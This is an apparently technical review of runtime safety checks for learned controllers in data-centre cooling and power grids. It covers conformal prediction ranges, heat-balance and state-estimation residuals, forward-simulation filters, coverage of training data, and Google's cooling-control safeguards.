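Suppose a model forecasts the water temperature in a cooling plant five minutes ahead. Engineers take 99 forecasts on data not used in training and sort their errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8°C, the range for the next forecast is the predicted temperature plus or minus 0.8°C. As long as the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the actual temperature falls within the range at least 90% of the time. For $n$ old errors and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the engineers use the error in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. The method doesn't require an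 accurate model, but a less accurate one produces a wider range.

The 90% is an average over all conditions. If heatwaves make up 5% of cases and the range misses every time in them, 94.7% success in the other cases still gives 90% overall. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) notes that ranges with correct average coverage can miss systematically in particular market conditions. (In this method, "coverage" means how often the range contains the outcome, not how much of the operating region the data represent.)

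When conditions change, even the average coverage can fail. If a chiller breaks down and forecast errors jump to 3°C, the old range of 0.8°C stays the same width and misses every time. The controller can also cause such a change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating a control policy may change the distribution of errors and invalidate the guarantee.

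### Adapting the range to new conditions

*Adaptive conformal inference* widens the range after a miss and narrows it after a success. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse the version

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha)$$

where $q_t$ is the half-width of the range in the temperature example, $\eta$ is the step size, and $e_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$°C, each miss widens the range by 0.45°C on either side and each success narrows it by 0.05°C. After the chiller failure, five misses are enough to widen the range from 0.8 to above 3°C. With $\eta=0.05$°C it takes 49 misses, about four hours of five-minute forecasts. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) observed similarly slow recovery in a related method with a low learning rate.

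The long-run guarantee assumes nothing about the data except that errors cannot exceed $B$. The number of misses then stays within $(B+\eta)/\eta$ of its target. With $B=10$°C and $\eta=0.05$°C, that allows about 200 extra misses. Over 10,000 forecasts, or 35 days, 200 misses change the miss rate by only two percentage points, but they could all fall within one emergency.

Large steps recover faster but keep the range fluctuating even in stable conditions. Gui and colleagues prove that an algorithm can keep the average miss rate over $T$ forecasts within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of its target on any data, and still do as well as ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when conditions are stable. They also prove that the trade-off starts beyond this rate, where any guarantee that tightens faster reduces accuracy in stable conditions.

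Good average coverage can hide runs of consecutive misses and ranges too wide to be useful. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compared six adaptive methods on 2,000 half-hours of electricity demand in New South Wales. Each method's ranges contained the actual demand between 92.7 and 95% of the time, but the longest run of consecutive misses varied from one to seven. One method's average range was infinitely wide, so at least one of its ranges gave the operator no information.

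Other methods adjust before an error occurs, by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the present. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for different weather and operating regimes. The method needs past errors from the same regime, which a plant does not have for its first heatwave with a chiller out of service. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that practical use of such methods has been held back because it is difficult to estimate how far conditions have shifted. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own guesses where true outcomes are not yet available. On image data, this reduced the loss of coverage but made predictions less specific.

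Conformal prediction can also warn of harm instead of unfamiliarity. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested this on simulated cars with learned controllers in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. For one car, the monitor predicted the distance to the nearest wall over the next five steps, subtracted a conformal allowance for error, and raised an alarm if less than 0.3 metres remained. In familiar conditions, predictions caught 40% of violations without an allowance and 66% with a standard conformal allowance. With five of the car's 21 distance sensors missing, they caught 48% without an allowance and 56% with the standard one. An adaptive allowance, combined with retraining on cases that the monitor had predicted badly, caught the most violations in nearly every test. However, the monitor used error-free data on the car's position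 and the obstacles, and few plants could provide the equivalent.

Adaptive methods also need to observe the outcome of each prediction. They can correct forecasts of what follows the chosen action, but cannot show that a different action would have been better.

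## Checking the controller against a physical model

A *residual* is the difference between a measurement and what a physical model predicts. A large residual shows that the plant or a sensor has changed, or that the model was wrong to begin with. A *forward simulation* uses a model to calculate what a proposed action would do, so that an operator or a program can reject the action before it takes effect. The transition detectors described earlier also compare predictions with outcomes, but they learn their predictions from data, whereas a physical model uses laws such as conservation of energy, which still hold in a heatwave unlike any in the plant's records.

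### A heat balance

In steady operation, cooling water removes heat at the rate

$$\dot Q=\dot m\,c\,\Delta T$$

where $\dot m$ is the flow, $\Delta T$ is how much the water warms, and $c$ is the specific heat of water, about 4.18 kJ per kilogram per kelvin. If 50 kg/s of water warms by 5 K on its way through a data centre, it carries away about 1,050 kW. Nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat, so if the servers draw 1,300 kW, some 250 kW is unaccounted for.

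| Possible explanation | What would close the gap | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The flow meter reads low | A true flow of 62 kg/s | Compare with pump speed or a second meter |
| A temperature sensor is wrong | A true warming of 6.2 K | Compare with a portable sensor |
| The power meter reads high, or includes another room | A true load of 1,050 kW | Add up the meters on the racks |
| Heat leaves by another route | 250 kW through outdoor air or a separate cooling unit | Inspect dampers and other units |
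| The load has just risen | Warmer water that has not yet reached the outlet sensor | Wait a few minutes |
| The room is storing heat | A rising room temperature | Watch the room temperature |

The last explanation is the urgent one. If the room contains 5,000 cubic metres of air, 250 kW would warm the air alone by about 2.5 K a minute. The real rise would be slower because walls and equipment also absorb heat. But if the room's temperature stays constant for half an hour, the room is probably not storing heat at 250 kW.

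Whether the 250 kW gap justifies an alarm depends on how accurate the sensors are. Suppose the typical error is 2% for the flow meter, 0.1 K for each of the two temperature sensors and 1% for the power meter. The typical combined error in the balance is then about 38 kW, and the gap is more than six times that. If the typical error of each temperature sensor is 0.5 K instead, the combined error is about 150 kW, and random error alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

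The heat balance can close even when the controller is wrong. In the earlier cooling example, the learned controller sends 11% less water than the plant needs. The smaller flow returns warmer, so once the temperatures settle, the heat carried by the water again matches the heat from the servers. The residual is then zero, even though the plant has lost its spare fan capacity.

### Residual tests in grid state estimation

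Grid operators run a larger version of this check. *State estimation* finds the voltages and flows that best fit all the measurements at once, given a model of which lines are in service. *Cyber-Physical Risk Assessment for False Data Injection Attacks Considering Moving Target Defences* (2022) gives the usual test for bad data, which raises an alarm when

$$\lVert z-H\hat x\rVert_2>\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2_{m-n,\alpha}}$$

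Here $z$ contains the $m$ measurements, $\hat x$ contains the $n$ estimated quantities, $H$ describes how the measurements depend on those quantities in the known topology, and $\sigma$ is the typical measurement error. The chi-squared value is the level that random errors stay below with probability $\alpha$, typically 95 or 99%.

In the earlier example of three lines to a town, line A always carries twice as much as B or C, so the flow on B determines the other two. With three readings and one unknown, $m-n=2$. If the meters are typically wrong by 2 MW and $\alpha$ is 99%, the threshold is $2\sqrt{9.21}$, or about 6.1 MW. Readings of 60, 30 and 30 MW fit the model exactly.

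Now suppose a storm brings down C, but the control centre's model still shows it in service. The meters read 80, 40 and 0 MW. The model's closest fit to these readings is 66.7, 33.3 and 33.3 MW, which leaves a residual of 36.5 MW and sets off the alarm.

The next step is to find the faulty measurement. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which divides each measurement's residual by that residual's expected spread. If the largest result exceeds a threshold, the program removes or corrects the corresponding measurement and estimates again, repeating until no result exceeds the threshold. This works well for the faults it targets, such as the communication problems and sensor malfunctions that *Moving-Horizon State Estimation for Power Networks and Synchronous Generators* (2022) lists.

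In the example, the scores are 11.5 for A, 3.7 for B and 18.3 for C, so the program removes the reading from C. The other two readings then fit the model perfectly, the alarm clears, and the program estimates 40 MW on a line that has fallen to the ground. It has discarded a correct measurement because the measurement conflicted with an outdated model. This is less likely in a real estimator, which has many more measurements and usually receives switch positions too. But a residual alone cannot show whether the measurement or the model is wrong.

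The test also needs more measurements than unknowns. If $m=n$, the model can normally fit any set of readings perfectly, so the residual is zero. The same would happen in the data centre if an engineer had no power meter and calculated the servers' load from the water readings.

*False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed that existing residual tests can miss measurement errors that are consistent with the grid model.

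### An accurate model and a bad action

Suppose the control centre does learn that C is down. The model now predicts 80 MW on A and 40 MW on B, which matches the meters, so every residual is zero. The learned controller then proposes to switch off A, as in the earlier example. No residual test can detect this error, because the model and the sensors are both correct. A forward simulation of the action puts 120 MW on B, which can carry only 70 MW, so the program rejects it.

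Human operators made an error of this kind on 4 November 2006, according to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of transmission operators in continental Europe. A line in northern Germany was close to its limit, and staff at the operator E.ON Netz connected two busbars in the substation at one end, expecting the current to fall by about 80 A. They were in a hurry and relied on judgement instead of a load-flow calculation. Simulations after the event showed that connecting the busbars had raised the current by 67 A.

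The line tripped two seconds later. About 15 seconds after that, the European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. An alarm based on measurements taken after the switch would have come too late to help.

### Filtering a learned policy's actions

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a forward simulation as an automatic filter on a learned policy's actions. The policy was trained on a 14-bus grid in the simulator that RL2Grid also uses, and could do nothing or disconnect one line. Before each action, the filter simulated the next step and replaced the action with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its limit.

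Malik also tested a two-level policy, in which a learned upper level chooses a goal for the grid's topology and a lower level carries it out. Each run lasted up to 200 steps. Peak loading is the highest load on any line as a share of its limit, averaged over the runs.

| Test | Policy | Steps survived, no filter | Steps survived, filter | Peak loading, no filter | Peak loading, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
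| Normal conditions | Ordinary | 164 | 188 | 92% | 89% |
| Forced line outage | Ordinary | 50 | 158 | 121% | 114% |
| Forced line outage | Two-level | – | 200 | – | 85% |
| Larger, unseen grid | Ordinary | 200 | 200 | 88% | 91% |
| Larger, unseen grid | Two-level | 200 | 200 | 98% | 87% |

The filter helped most after a forced outage, when the ordinary policy survived three times as long with it as without it. Peak loading still averaged 114%, well above the level the filter was meant to enforce, probably because an outage can overload a line before the controller acts. The filter then had no better action to substitute than doing nothing, which leaves the overload in place.

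The filter's direct intervention contributed little to the two-level policy's success after outages. The filter blocked an average of 0.25 actions per run for this policy, compared with 23.6 for the ordinary policy. Malik does not report how the two-level policy performed after outages without the filter.

On the larger grid, every version, including the ordinary policy without a filter, survived all 200 steps. The test therefore gives no evidence that filtering prevents failures on unfamiliar grids, although the filter did lower the two-level policy's peak loading.

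A filter also cannot make up for a poor policy. Under normal conditions, a version that apparently chose actions at random and passed them through the filter lasted 102 steps, far fewer than the learned policy lasted without the filter. De Jong and colleagues found that simulating actions prevented some failures, which is consistent with this because their networks usually proposed a reasonable action and the simulation had to catch only an occasional bad one.

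These results are preliminary. The preprint still contains placeholder text and conflicting details. For example, it gives the larger grid 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. More importantly, the filter made its predictions with the same simulator that then carried out the action, so its model of the grid was almost perfect. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast substitute model or conservative approximations.

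### When both checks fail together

A residual test and a forward simulation give two layers of protection only if no single fault, such as an outdated topology, can disable both. If the simulation takes the town's demand of 120 MW from a meter but still lists C as in service, it predicts 60 MW each on B and C after A is switched off. Both are below the 70 MW limit, so the filter approves the action that blacks out the town. The residual test could have exposed the outdated topology, but in the example the program had already removed the evidence.

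Something similar happened before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. A regional coordinator's state estimator gave no reliable results for most of the afternoon, partly because its model showed lines in service that were not, and partly because an analyst forgot to switch its automatic runs back on. The coordinator's program for simulating further outages was also unavailable because it depended on the estimator's output. In this case the mismatch was visible, but staff took hours to find and correct it, and both tools returned to automatic operation only about two minutes before the cascade began.

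A simulation can predict the flows correctly and still approve a dangerous action if it uses the wrong limits. In the 2006 disturbance, the line's protection was set to trip at 3,000 A at E.ON Netz's end but at 2,100 A at the neighbouring company RWE's end. E.ON Netz told the investigators that its dispatchers did not know the lower figure, although RWE maintained that it had supplied it. A filter that used only E.ON Netz's limits could have predicted the extra 67 A exactly and still approved the switch. Comparing the current before and after the switch would have been safer, because it would have shown that an action meant to relieve the line was loading it further.

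**Shared sensors.** Suppose a cooling plant's load reading sticks at 80 while the true load is 120. The controller from the earlier example then sends a flow of 64. A simulation that starts from the same reading also gives 64 as sufficient, although the plant needs 144. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) notes more generally that no monitor can tell two situations apart if they produce identical measurements. A heat balance would catch the stuck reading if it used a separate power meter, but not if it used the meter that produced the reading.

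The same model can also be used to train a controller and to check it. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a *digital twin*, a simulation updated with sensor data from the real plant, to train cooling policies and evaluate them before use. Experts also review the policies. On a real data-centre cooling system, the platform cut energy use by up to 4.09% compared with conventional control and met all service requirements. But training favors policies that score well in the twin, including those that score well because the twin is wrong, much as offline learning picks actions whose values it overestimates. These policies will then tend to pass evaluation in the same twin.

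*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes a design for supervising a nuclear plant that has a similar overlap. The detailed simulation of the plant is too slow for training, so a neural network learns to imitate it. The learned policy trains on this network, and the module that enforces the plant's limits also uses a neural network model of the same simulated plant.

Grid controllers also need fast checks. Many simulate candidate actions before choosing one, according to *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026). The paper's method instead uses a graph network, trained on simulator results, to predict the highest line loading after each action. This takes less computation, but any errors in the simulator carry over to the network's predictions.

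To keep the checks independent of the controller, at least one measurement in the balance should come from a sensor that the controller does not use. The simulation needs up-to-date switch positions, and limits confirmed by the equipment's owner. Its model should come from different data or different equations than the model used to train the controller. Engineers can test both checks by simulating one fault at a time, such as a stuck sensor or a line with the wrong status, and recording whether either check responds.

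### Watching the model during operation

No choice of model removes the need to check it against the plant. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that purely physical models are usually slow to compute and may leave out important detail, while models learned purely from data may fail outside their training range. A common compromise is to train a network with an extra penalty for breaking physical laws:

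$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{data}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{physics}}$$

The penalty, with weight $\lambda$, discourages violations at the points where training calculates it but does not rule them out elsewhere, so the network's output can still violate conservation of energy in an unfamiliar state.

*BALLAST* (2026) is a security system for industrial plants in which a learned agent proposes changes to the control network and a digital twin forecasts how the added delay would affect the physical process. The system widens the forecast by the 99th percentile of the twin's past errors and blocks the change if the widened range leaves the safe region. If the limit were 25°C and the margin 0.5°C, it would allow a forecast of 24.3°C and block one of 24.7°C. The margin comes from held-out data, so it may be far too small after a chiller fails. A separate residual monitor based on physical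 equations therefore checks the twin, even when the agent has proposed no change.

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes a general monitor for models that predict probabilities. At each step, the monitor scores the prediction against the state that follows and updates a running average of the scores, with an error range that holds at every step with high probability. A second version can often establish which of two models is better after a few hundred observations. At a plant that records its state every five minutes, 300 observations take 25 hours.

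A running average also responds slowly to a late change. After a year of accurate five-minute forecasts, a full day of bad ones would move the average less than 0.3% of the way from a good score to a bad one. An engineer could restart the average every few hours, but each new average would begin with few observations and a wide error range. For a sudden failure, a threshold on each residual will usually give an earlier alarm.

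## Measuring and extending training-data coverage

Engineers can look for gaps in the training data before putting a controller into service. *Coverage* is the share of the operating region that the training or test data represent, by a stated measure. State coverage counts operating conditions, such as loads and temperatures. Action coverage counts the commands in the data for those conditions, and these commands can be very few. In the simulated reactor described earlier, the logged coolant settings spanned less than 4% of the available range. Combination coverage counts conditions, or conditions and commands, that occur together.

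### Cells, pairs and distances

The simplest way to measure coverage is to divide each variable into bins and count how many of the resulting cells contain at least one record. A cooling plant with ten variables and five bins for each would have $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ cells. A year of five-minute data contains 105,120 records, which would fill only 1.1% of the cells even if each record landed in a different one. The real share would be much lower because conditions change slowly. If the plant typically stayed in one cell for an hour, a year of data would fill at most 8,760 cells, or 0.09%.

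Such a low figure is hard to interpret, because many of the cells may be physically impossible. Venzke, Molzahn and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Efficient Creation of Datasets for Data-Driven Power System Applications*, note that a 118-bus grid has 72 control variables, so ten settings for each would make $10^{72}$ operating points. They ruled out impossible regions using a simplified version of the grid's equations, which allows every operating point the real equations allow and some they don't. Any region where the simplified equations have no solution is therefore impossible for the real grid too. On test grids of up to 500 buses, this left between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-40}$ of the original volume. A dataset that fills a tiny share of all cells could therefore cover most of a grid's possible operating points or almost none of them.

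Pairwise coverage asks for less. It counts how many combinations of two variables' values appear in the data, whatever the other variables are doing. The idea comes from software testing, where interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures, according to Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. For combinations of $t$ variables, their formula is

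$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where $D^t$ is the set of combinations in the data and $U^t$ is the set of valid ones. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of bins, which makes 1,125 in total.

| Variables taken together | Possible combinations | Most that 50 records can cover | Most that a year can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1,125 | 100% | 100% |
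| 3 | 15,000 | 40% | 100% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.0005% | 1.1% |

Fifty well-chosen records can cover every combination of values for any two variables, but they miss at least 75 of the 125 combinations (60%) for any three.

Ordinary operating records can have the same kind of gap. Suppose a plant's records include hot afternoons with heavy server load, hot weekends with a chiller out of service and little load, and winter days with a chiller out and heavy load. The records cover every pair of conditions, but they never show hot weather, heavy load and a chiller outage together, when the plant has the least spare capacity.

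Cell and pair counts also don't reflect how much data a bin contains or where in the bin the data lies. One record at a load of 81 marks the whole bin from 80 to 100 as covered, although it gives little information about a load of 99.

The distance to the nearest training point avoids bins altogether:

$$d(x)=\min_i\lVert x-x_i\rVert$$

Here $x$ is the state in question and the $x_i$ are the training records. This measure depends heavily on how the engineer scales the variables. If all ten run from 0 to 1, a state that differs from its nearest record by 0.1 in every variable has a distance of $\sqrt{10\times0.01}\approx0.32$. A state that matches its nearest record in nine variables but differs by 0.32 in outdoor temperature, nearly a third of the range, has the same distance, even though the first difference may be ordinary variation and the second may be an extreme heatwave. A single faulty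 reading in the training data can also make a dangerous state look close to familiar ones.

### Neuron coverage

Some researchers measure coverage inside the neural network instead. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates, and presented it as a good measure of how thorough a test is. Neuron coverage resembles code coverage, which counts how many lines of a program a test runs.

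Critics found that high neuron coverage can be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the units, and reports that unusual behaviour still appeared after coverage was complete. Coverage also varies between networks. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated between 58% and 84% of the units, depending on the network. Another 2019 study reached the conclusion given in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

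The earlier cooling example shows why neuron coverage can fail for a controller. The same units are active at load 120 as at load 80, the edge of the training data, so a test at 120 would not increase coverage, even though the water flow there is 11% too low.

Cody and colleagues dispute the related criticism that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural inputs. But their evidence is about coverage of data features, so it does not support measures based on the network's internal units.

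### Stretching historical demand

Once engineers have found a gap, they can generate data to fill it. More varied training data can widen a controller's range, as it did for the signal controller trained on three demand patterns instead of one. The most developed tools for generating data are for power grids, partly because real records are scarce. *PGLearn* (2025) notes that privacy and security rules prevent grid operators from publishing their datasets.

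The usual method of generating training data takes one typical state of the grid and varies each load at random, often by up to 20% either way. Baù, Perbellini and Grillo (2025) explain in *A Principled Framework to Evaluate Quality of AC-OPF Datasets for Machine Learning* that this hardly changes total demand, because increases in some loads cancel decreases in others. With $n$ similar loads, the relative spread of the total shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A load that varies evenly within 20% of its average has a standard deviation of 11.5%, but the total of 100 such loads of equal size has a standard deviation of only 1.15%. A heatwave that raises total demand by 15% is then 13 standard deviations from the average, so the dataset would practically never contain one.

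Total demand largely determines which power stations run, so generator output in such datasets barely varies either. Baù and colleagues measured this variety with normalised entropy, which is 0% if a generator always produces the same amount and 100% if it uses every part of its range equally often. With their 100 bins, a generator that is off half the time and at full power the other half scores 15%. In the five largest grids they tested, at least 80% of generators scored below 5% when loads varied by 20%, and at least half did when loads varied by 100%.

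Their own method draws the total load first, evenly across its possible range, and then picks individual loads that add up to it. Average entropy on those five grids was 12 to 20%, compared with 6 to 14% with the wider random variation. These scores are still low, partly because the cheapest way to run a grid keeps most generators at their upper or lower limit.

Another approach starts from recorded demand. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2025), in *gridfm-datakit-v1*, calculate each load as

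$$\tilde p_{i,t}=p_i\times\text{ref}_t\times\epsilon_{i,t}$$

where $p_i$ is the typical load at point $i$, $\text{ref}_t$ follows a real profile of total demand over time, and $\epsilon_{i,t}$ is random variation at that point. The tool stretches the profile so that its peak is close to the highest demand the grid can serve, which may be well above anything in the records. But all loads still rise and fall together, apart from the independent random part. A lockdown that empties offices and fills homes shifts whole groups of loads in opposite directions, and this formula would almost never produce that pattern.

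### Sampling near a security limit

Random sampling can also miss the states where a small change makes the grid unsafe. *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* (Giraud, Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for these states. A state counts as secure if it respects the grid's operating limits and has a damping ratio of at least 3%, which means that oscillations after a small disturbance die away quickly enough. The program starts from a workable state and adjusts the generators to bring the damping ratio closer to 3%, taking smaller steps as it approaches. On two test grids, 85% and 79% of the resulting states had damping ratios between 2.75% and 3.25%.

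They then trained a simple classifier on three kinds of data to tell secure states from insecure ones. The importance sampling in the table finds a few states near the limit, fits a normal distribution to them and draws more states from it. The scores range from 0 to 1 and fall when the classifier labels a secure state insecure or an insecure state secure.

| Training data | Uniform test, 39-bus grid | Near-limit test, 39-bus grid | Uniform test, 162-bus grid | Near-limit test, 162-bus grid |
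|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Importance sampling | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Step-by-step search | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

An engineer who tested the first classifier only on data like its training data would have found it almost perfect. The near-limit test somewhat favours the step-by-step search, because the same search produced the test states. Giraud and colleagues warn that a dataset also needs states far from the limit and a balance of secure and insecure states. In a separate test on the larger grid, balancing the training data raised the near-limit score from 0.59 to 0.85. These models only classify states, so the results do not show how much the same data would improve a controller.

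### Generating outages

Most grid datasets include the loss of only one component at a time, although Puech and colleagues note that ten or more branches (lines or transformers) can switch on or off in a real grid in a day. Their tool can remove any number of lines, transformers and generators. It can either list every combination up to a chosen size or draw combinations at random, and it rejects any that would split the grid.

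The tool first finds the cheapest generator settings for the intact grid, then removes components without changing those settings. This imitates an unexpected outage, and at least one branch was overloaded in 79% of the scenarios in the paper's comparison. Many other tools find new settings that respect every limit after the outage, so their data contain no overloads. A controller trained only on such data would have no examples of the overloads that can follow an outage, when an operator most needs help.

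*OPF-Learn* (Joswig-Jones, Baker and Zamzam, 2021) was an earlier attempt to measure how much of the feasible region a dataset reaches. It counted the distinct sets of limits that a grid reached, for example one line at full capacity and two generators at maximum output. In 10,000 samples of a 30-bus grid, its method produced 9,931 sets, while the usual random variation produced seven. Neural networks trained on the usual data had errors roughly ten to several hundred thousand times larger when tested on the wider dataset.

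However, 10,000 samples could contain at most 10,000 sets, and the count was still rising when sampling stopped at 9,931, so it doesn't show how many sets remain to be found. It also ignores how much the sets differ. When Baù and colleagues compared whole patterns of limits, they found the *OPF-Learn* data no more diverse than ordinary random samples. They conclude that the field lacks a widely accepted measure of dataset quality. The available figures are therefore proxies for the share of the feasible region that a dataset reaches, which nobody can yet calculate for a large grid.

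Comparing generated states with real records has the same difficulty. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) generated 15,000 states for a 1,200-node model of the Hydro-Québec grid and compared them with operating records from 2024. The entropies of the two sets were close for every quantity except reactive power demand, which varied more in the real data. But entropy measures how widely values are spread, not where they lie, so loads spread evenly between 40 and 60 have the same entropy as loads spread evenly between 60 and 80. A close match with one year's records also gives little evidence about states too rare to occur in that year.

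### Training an adversary

Engineers can train a second program, an adversary, to find bad conditions instead of specifying them in advance. Pan and colleagues' adversary, which disconnected power lines, did this for grid controllers. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) did it for congestion control, to compare learned controllers with hand-written ones and to produce training data that would make learned ones more robust. Its adversary varies the capacity of an emulated link over time to make the controller waste as much of it as possible. A cap on the average size of these changes keeps the conditions plausible.

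Link use fell by 12 percentage points for Orca and 7 for *Canopy*, both learned controllers, and by 17 to 30 points for four hand-written controllers, including 19 for Cubic. Retraining Orca on the adversary's conditions raised its link use under attack from 85.5% to 91.7% and changed its performance in ordinary conditions by less than 1%.

These results are consistent with the failures described earlier on long paths and links shared with other senders, because the adversary in these tests could change only the link's capacity, while the path delay stayed fixed. Even a thorough adversarial search covers only the conditions that its designers allow it to vary.

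### Why full coverage does not prove safety

Measured coverage of the operating region depends on which variables the engineers listed, so a controller whose training data appears to cover the whole region may still meet unfamiliar states and be unsafe in them. Suppose a coverage map of a cooling plant uses only outdoor temperature and server load, with five bins each, and the records fill all 25 cells. Adding chiller status, in or out of service, doubles the number of cells to 50. If every chiller outage happened in the coldest temperature bin, the records fill at most five of the 25 out-of-service cells. Coverage falls from 100% to 60% or less, although neither the plant nor the data have changed.

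Cody and colleagues observed a similar effect when they trained an image classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its position on a map learned from the upright images. Coverage correlated with accuracy, but the correlation disappeared when they left out the map position, because rotation barely changes the other three features.

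ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise even when no component is faulty. It sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them, and aims to shrink both hazardous groups. A coverage map helps because an empty cell describes a condition that engineers can simulate. But the map has no cell for scenarios that depend on a variable nobody has listed, so those scenarios stay in the unknown group.

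In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for data that are both complete and representative. Complete data cover the whole range of intended conditions, and representative data contain each condition about as often as it occurs in service. It can be hard to meet both requirements with one dataset. If a heatwave coincides with a chiller failure for one hour in ten years, a representative year of five-minute records contains about one record of that state, far too few to train on. Engineers can add simulated examples to the training data and keep a separate, representative set to estimate everyday performance.

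Even a dataset that covers every operating state does not guarantee good decisions. The controller may have a badly chosen reward, or the data may contain only poor actions for some states.

### A coverage map as a warning

Engineers can keep the list of covered pairs after training and set an alarm for any new state containing a pair that isn't on it. With ten variables, each check takes 45 look-ups for pairs or 120 for three-way combinations, both trivial for a computer. The alarm can also show which combination is unfamiliar, such as "outdoor temperature above 35°C with chiller 2 out of service", whereas a novelty score is a single number. Checking all ten variables together would be far less useful, because a year of records covers so few of the possible combinations that many ordinary states would set off the alarm.

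The same check can cover commands before they take effect. If the proposed water flow is added as an eleventh variable, ten more look-ups show whether the data contain that flow at the current load, at the current temperature and so on.

Cody and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how well such an alarm might work, although it used images, not a controller. The table divides rotated images into those that contained a pair of features absent from the training data and those that did not.

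| Rotation | Share of images with a new pair | Accuracy without a new pair | Accuracy with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.6% | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 16.8% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 31.5% | 21% | 9% |

A new pair was a good predictor of classifier error at every angle. But at 90°, more than two-thirds of the images had no new pair, and the classifier was wrong on 79% of those. An operator should therefore not treat the absence of a coverage alarm as evidence that the controller is working. The experiment also used the correct digit as a feature, and that information would not be available to a monitor in service.

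Unlike most monitors, a coverage map can also be used to identify an unfamiliar state before it occurs. If a plant manager plans to take a chiller out of service on Thursday and the forecast is for 36°C, the map can show on Monday that the training data contain no such day. The manager can postpone the maintenance or have the conventional controller run the plant.

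## Confidence limits in Google's cooling control

A *confidence gate* checks each decision as the controller makes it, unlike a coverage map. It blocks an action or hands control to a fallback controller when the estimated uncertainty is too high. The best-known industrial use is in cooling Google's data centres.

### From recommendations to direct control

The first version of Google's cooling control only made recommendations to people. Google (2016) trained an ensemble of neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would keep the data centre within operating limits. Google reported up to 40% less cooling energy at a live data centre and published a chart of one typical test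 day. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics later faulted the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

Operators told the developers that vetting and carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (August 2018), Gamble and Gao announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly at several data centres. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud receives the sensor readings, predicts the results of possible actions, and sends the actions it selects to the plant. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards.

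| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes low-confidence actions before the program chooses |
| Two-layer verification | Checks the chosen action against the operators' limits in the cloud, then against the plant's own limits on site |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud program and the plant in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Checks that the learned controller is not breaking safety limits |
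| Automatic failover | Moves the system to a neutral state if it breaks one |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Backup rules | Run the plant after the learned controller exits |
| Human override | Lets operators overrule any action at any time |

The first two safeguards can stop a wrong action before it takes effect. Verification checks the action against human-written limits, so it will pass an action that is within every limit but wrong for the conditions, such as the water flow that was 11% too low in the earlier cooling example. Only the uncertainty estimate might catch that action in advance. Monitoring and failover respond after the plant has broken a limit, and the backup rules then have to bring the plant back from the state the learned controller left it in.

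Gamble and Gao also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. This helps the uncertainty estimate because the controller has fewer unusual settings to evaluate. But the restriction limits only the controller's choices, not the weather or the equipment, so a chiller can still fail on a hot afternoon. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured, which would probably lead the controller to use settings for which it had less data.

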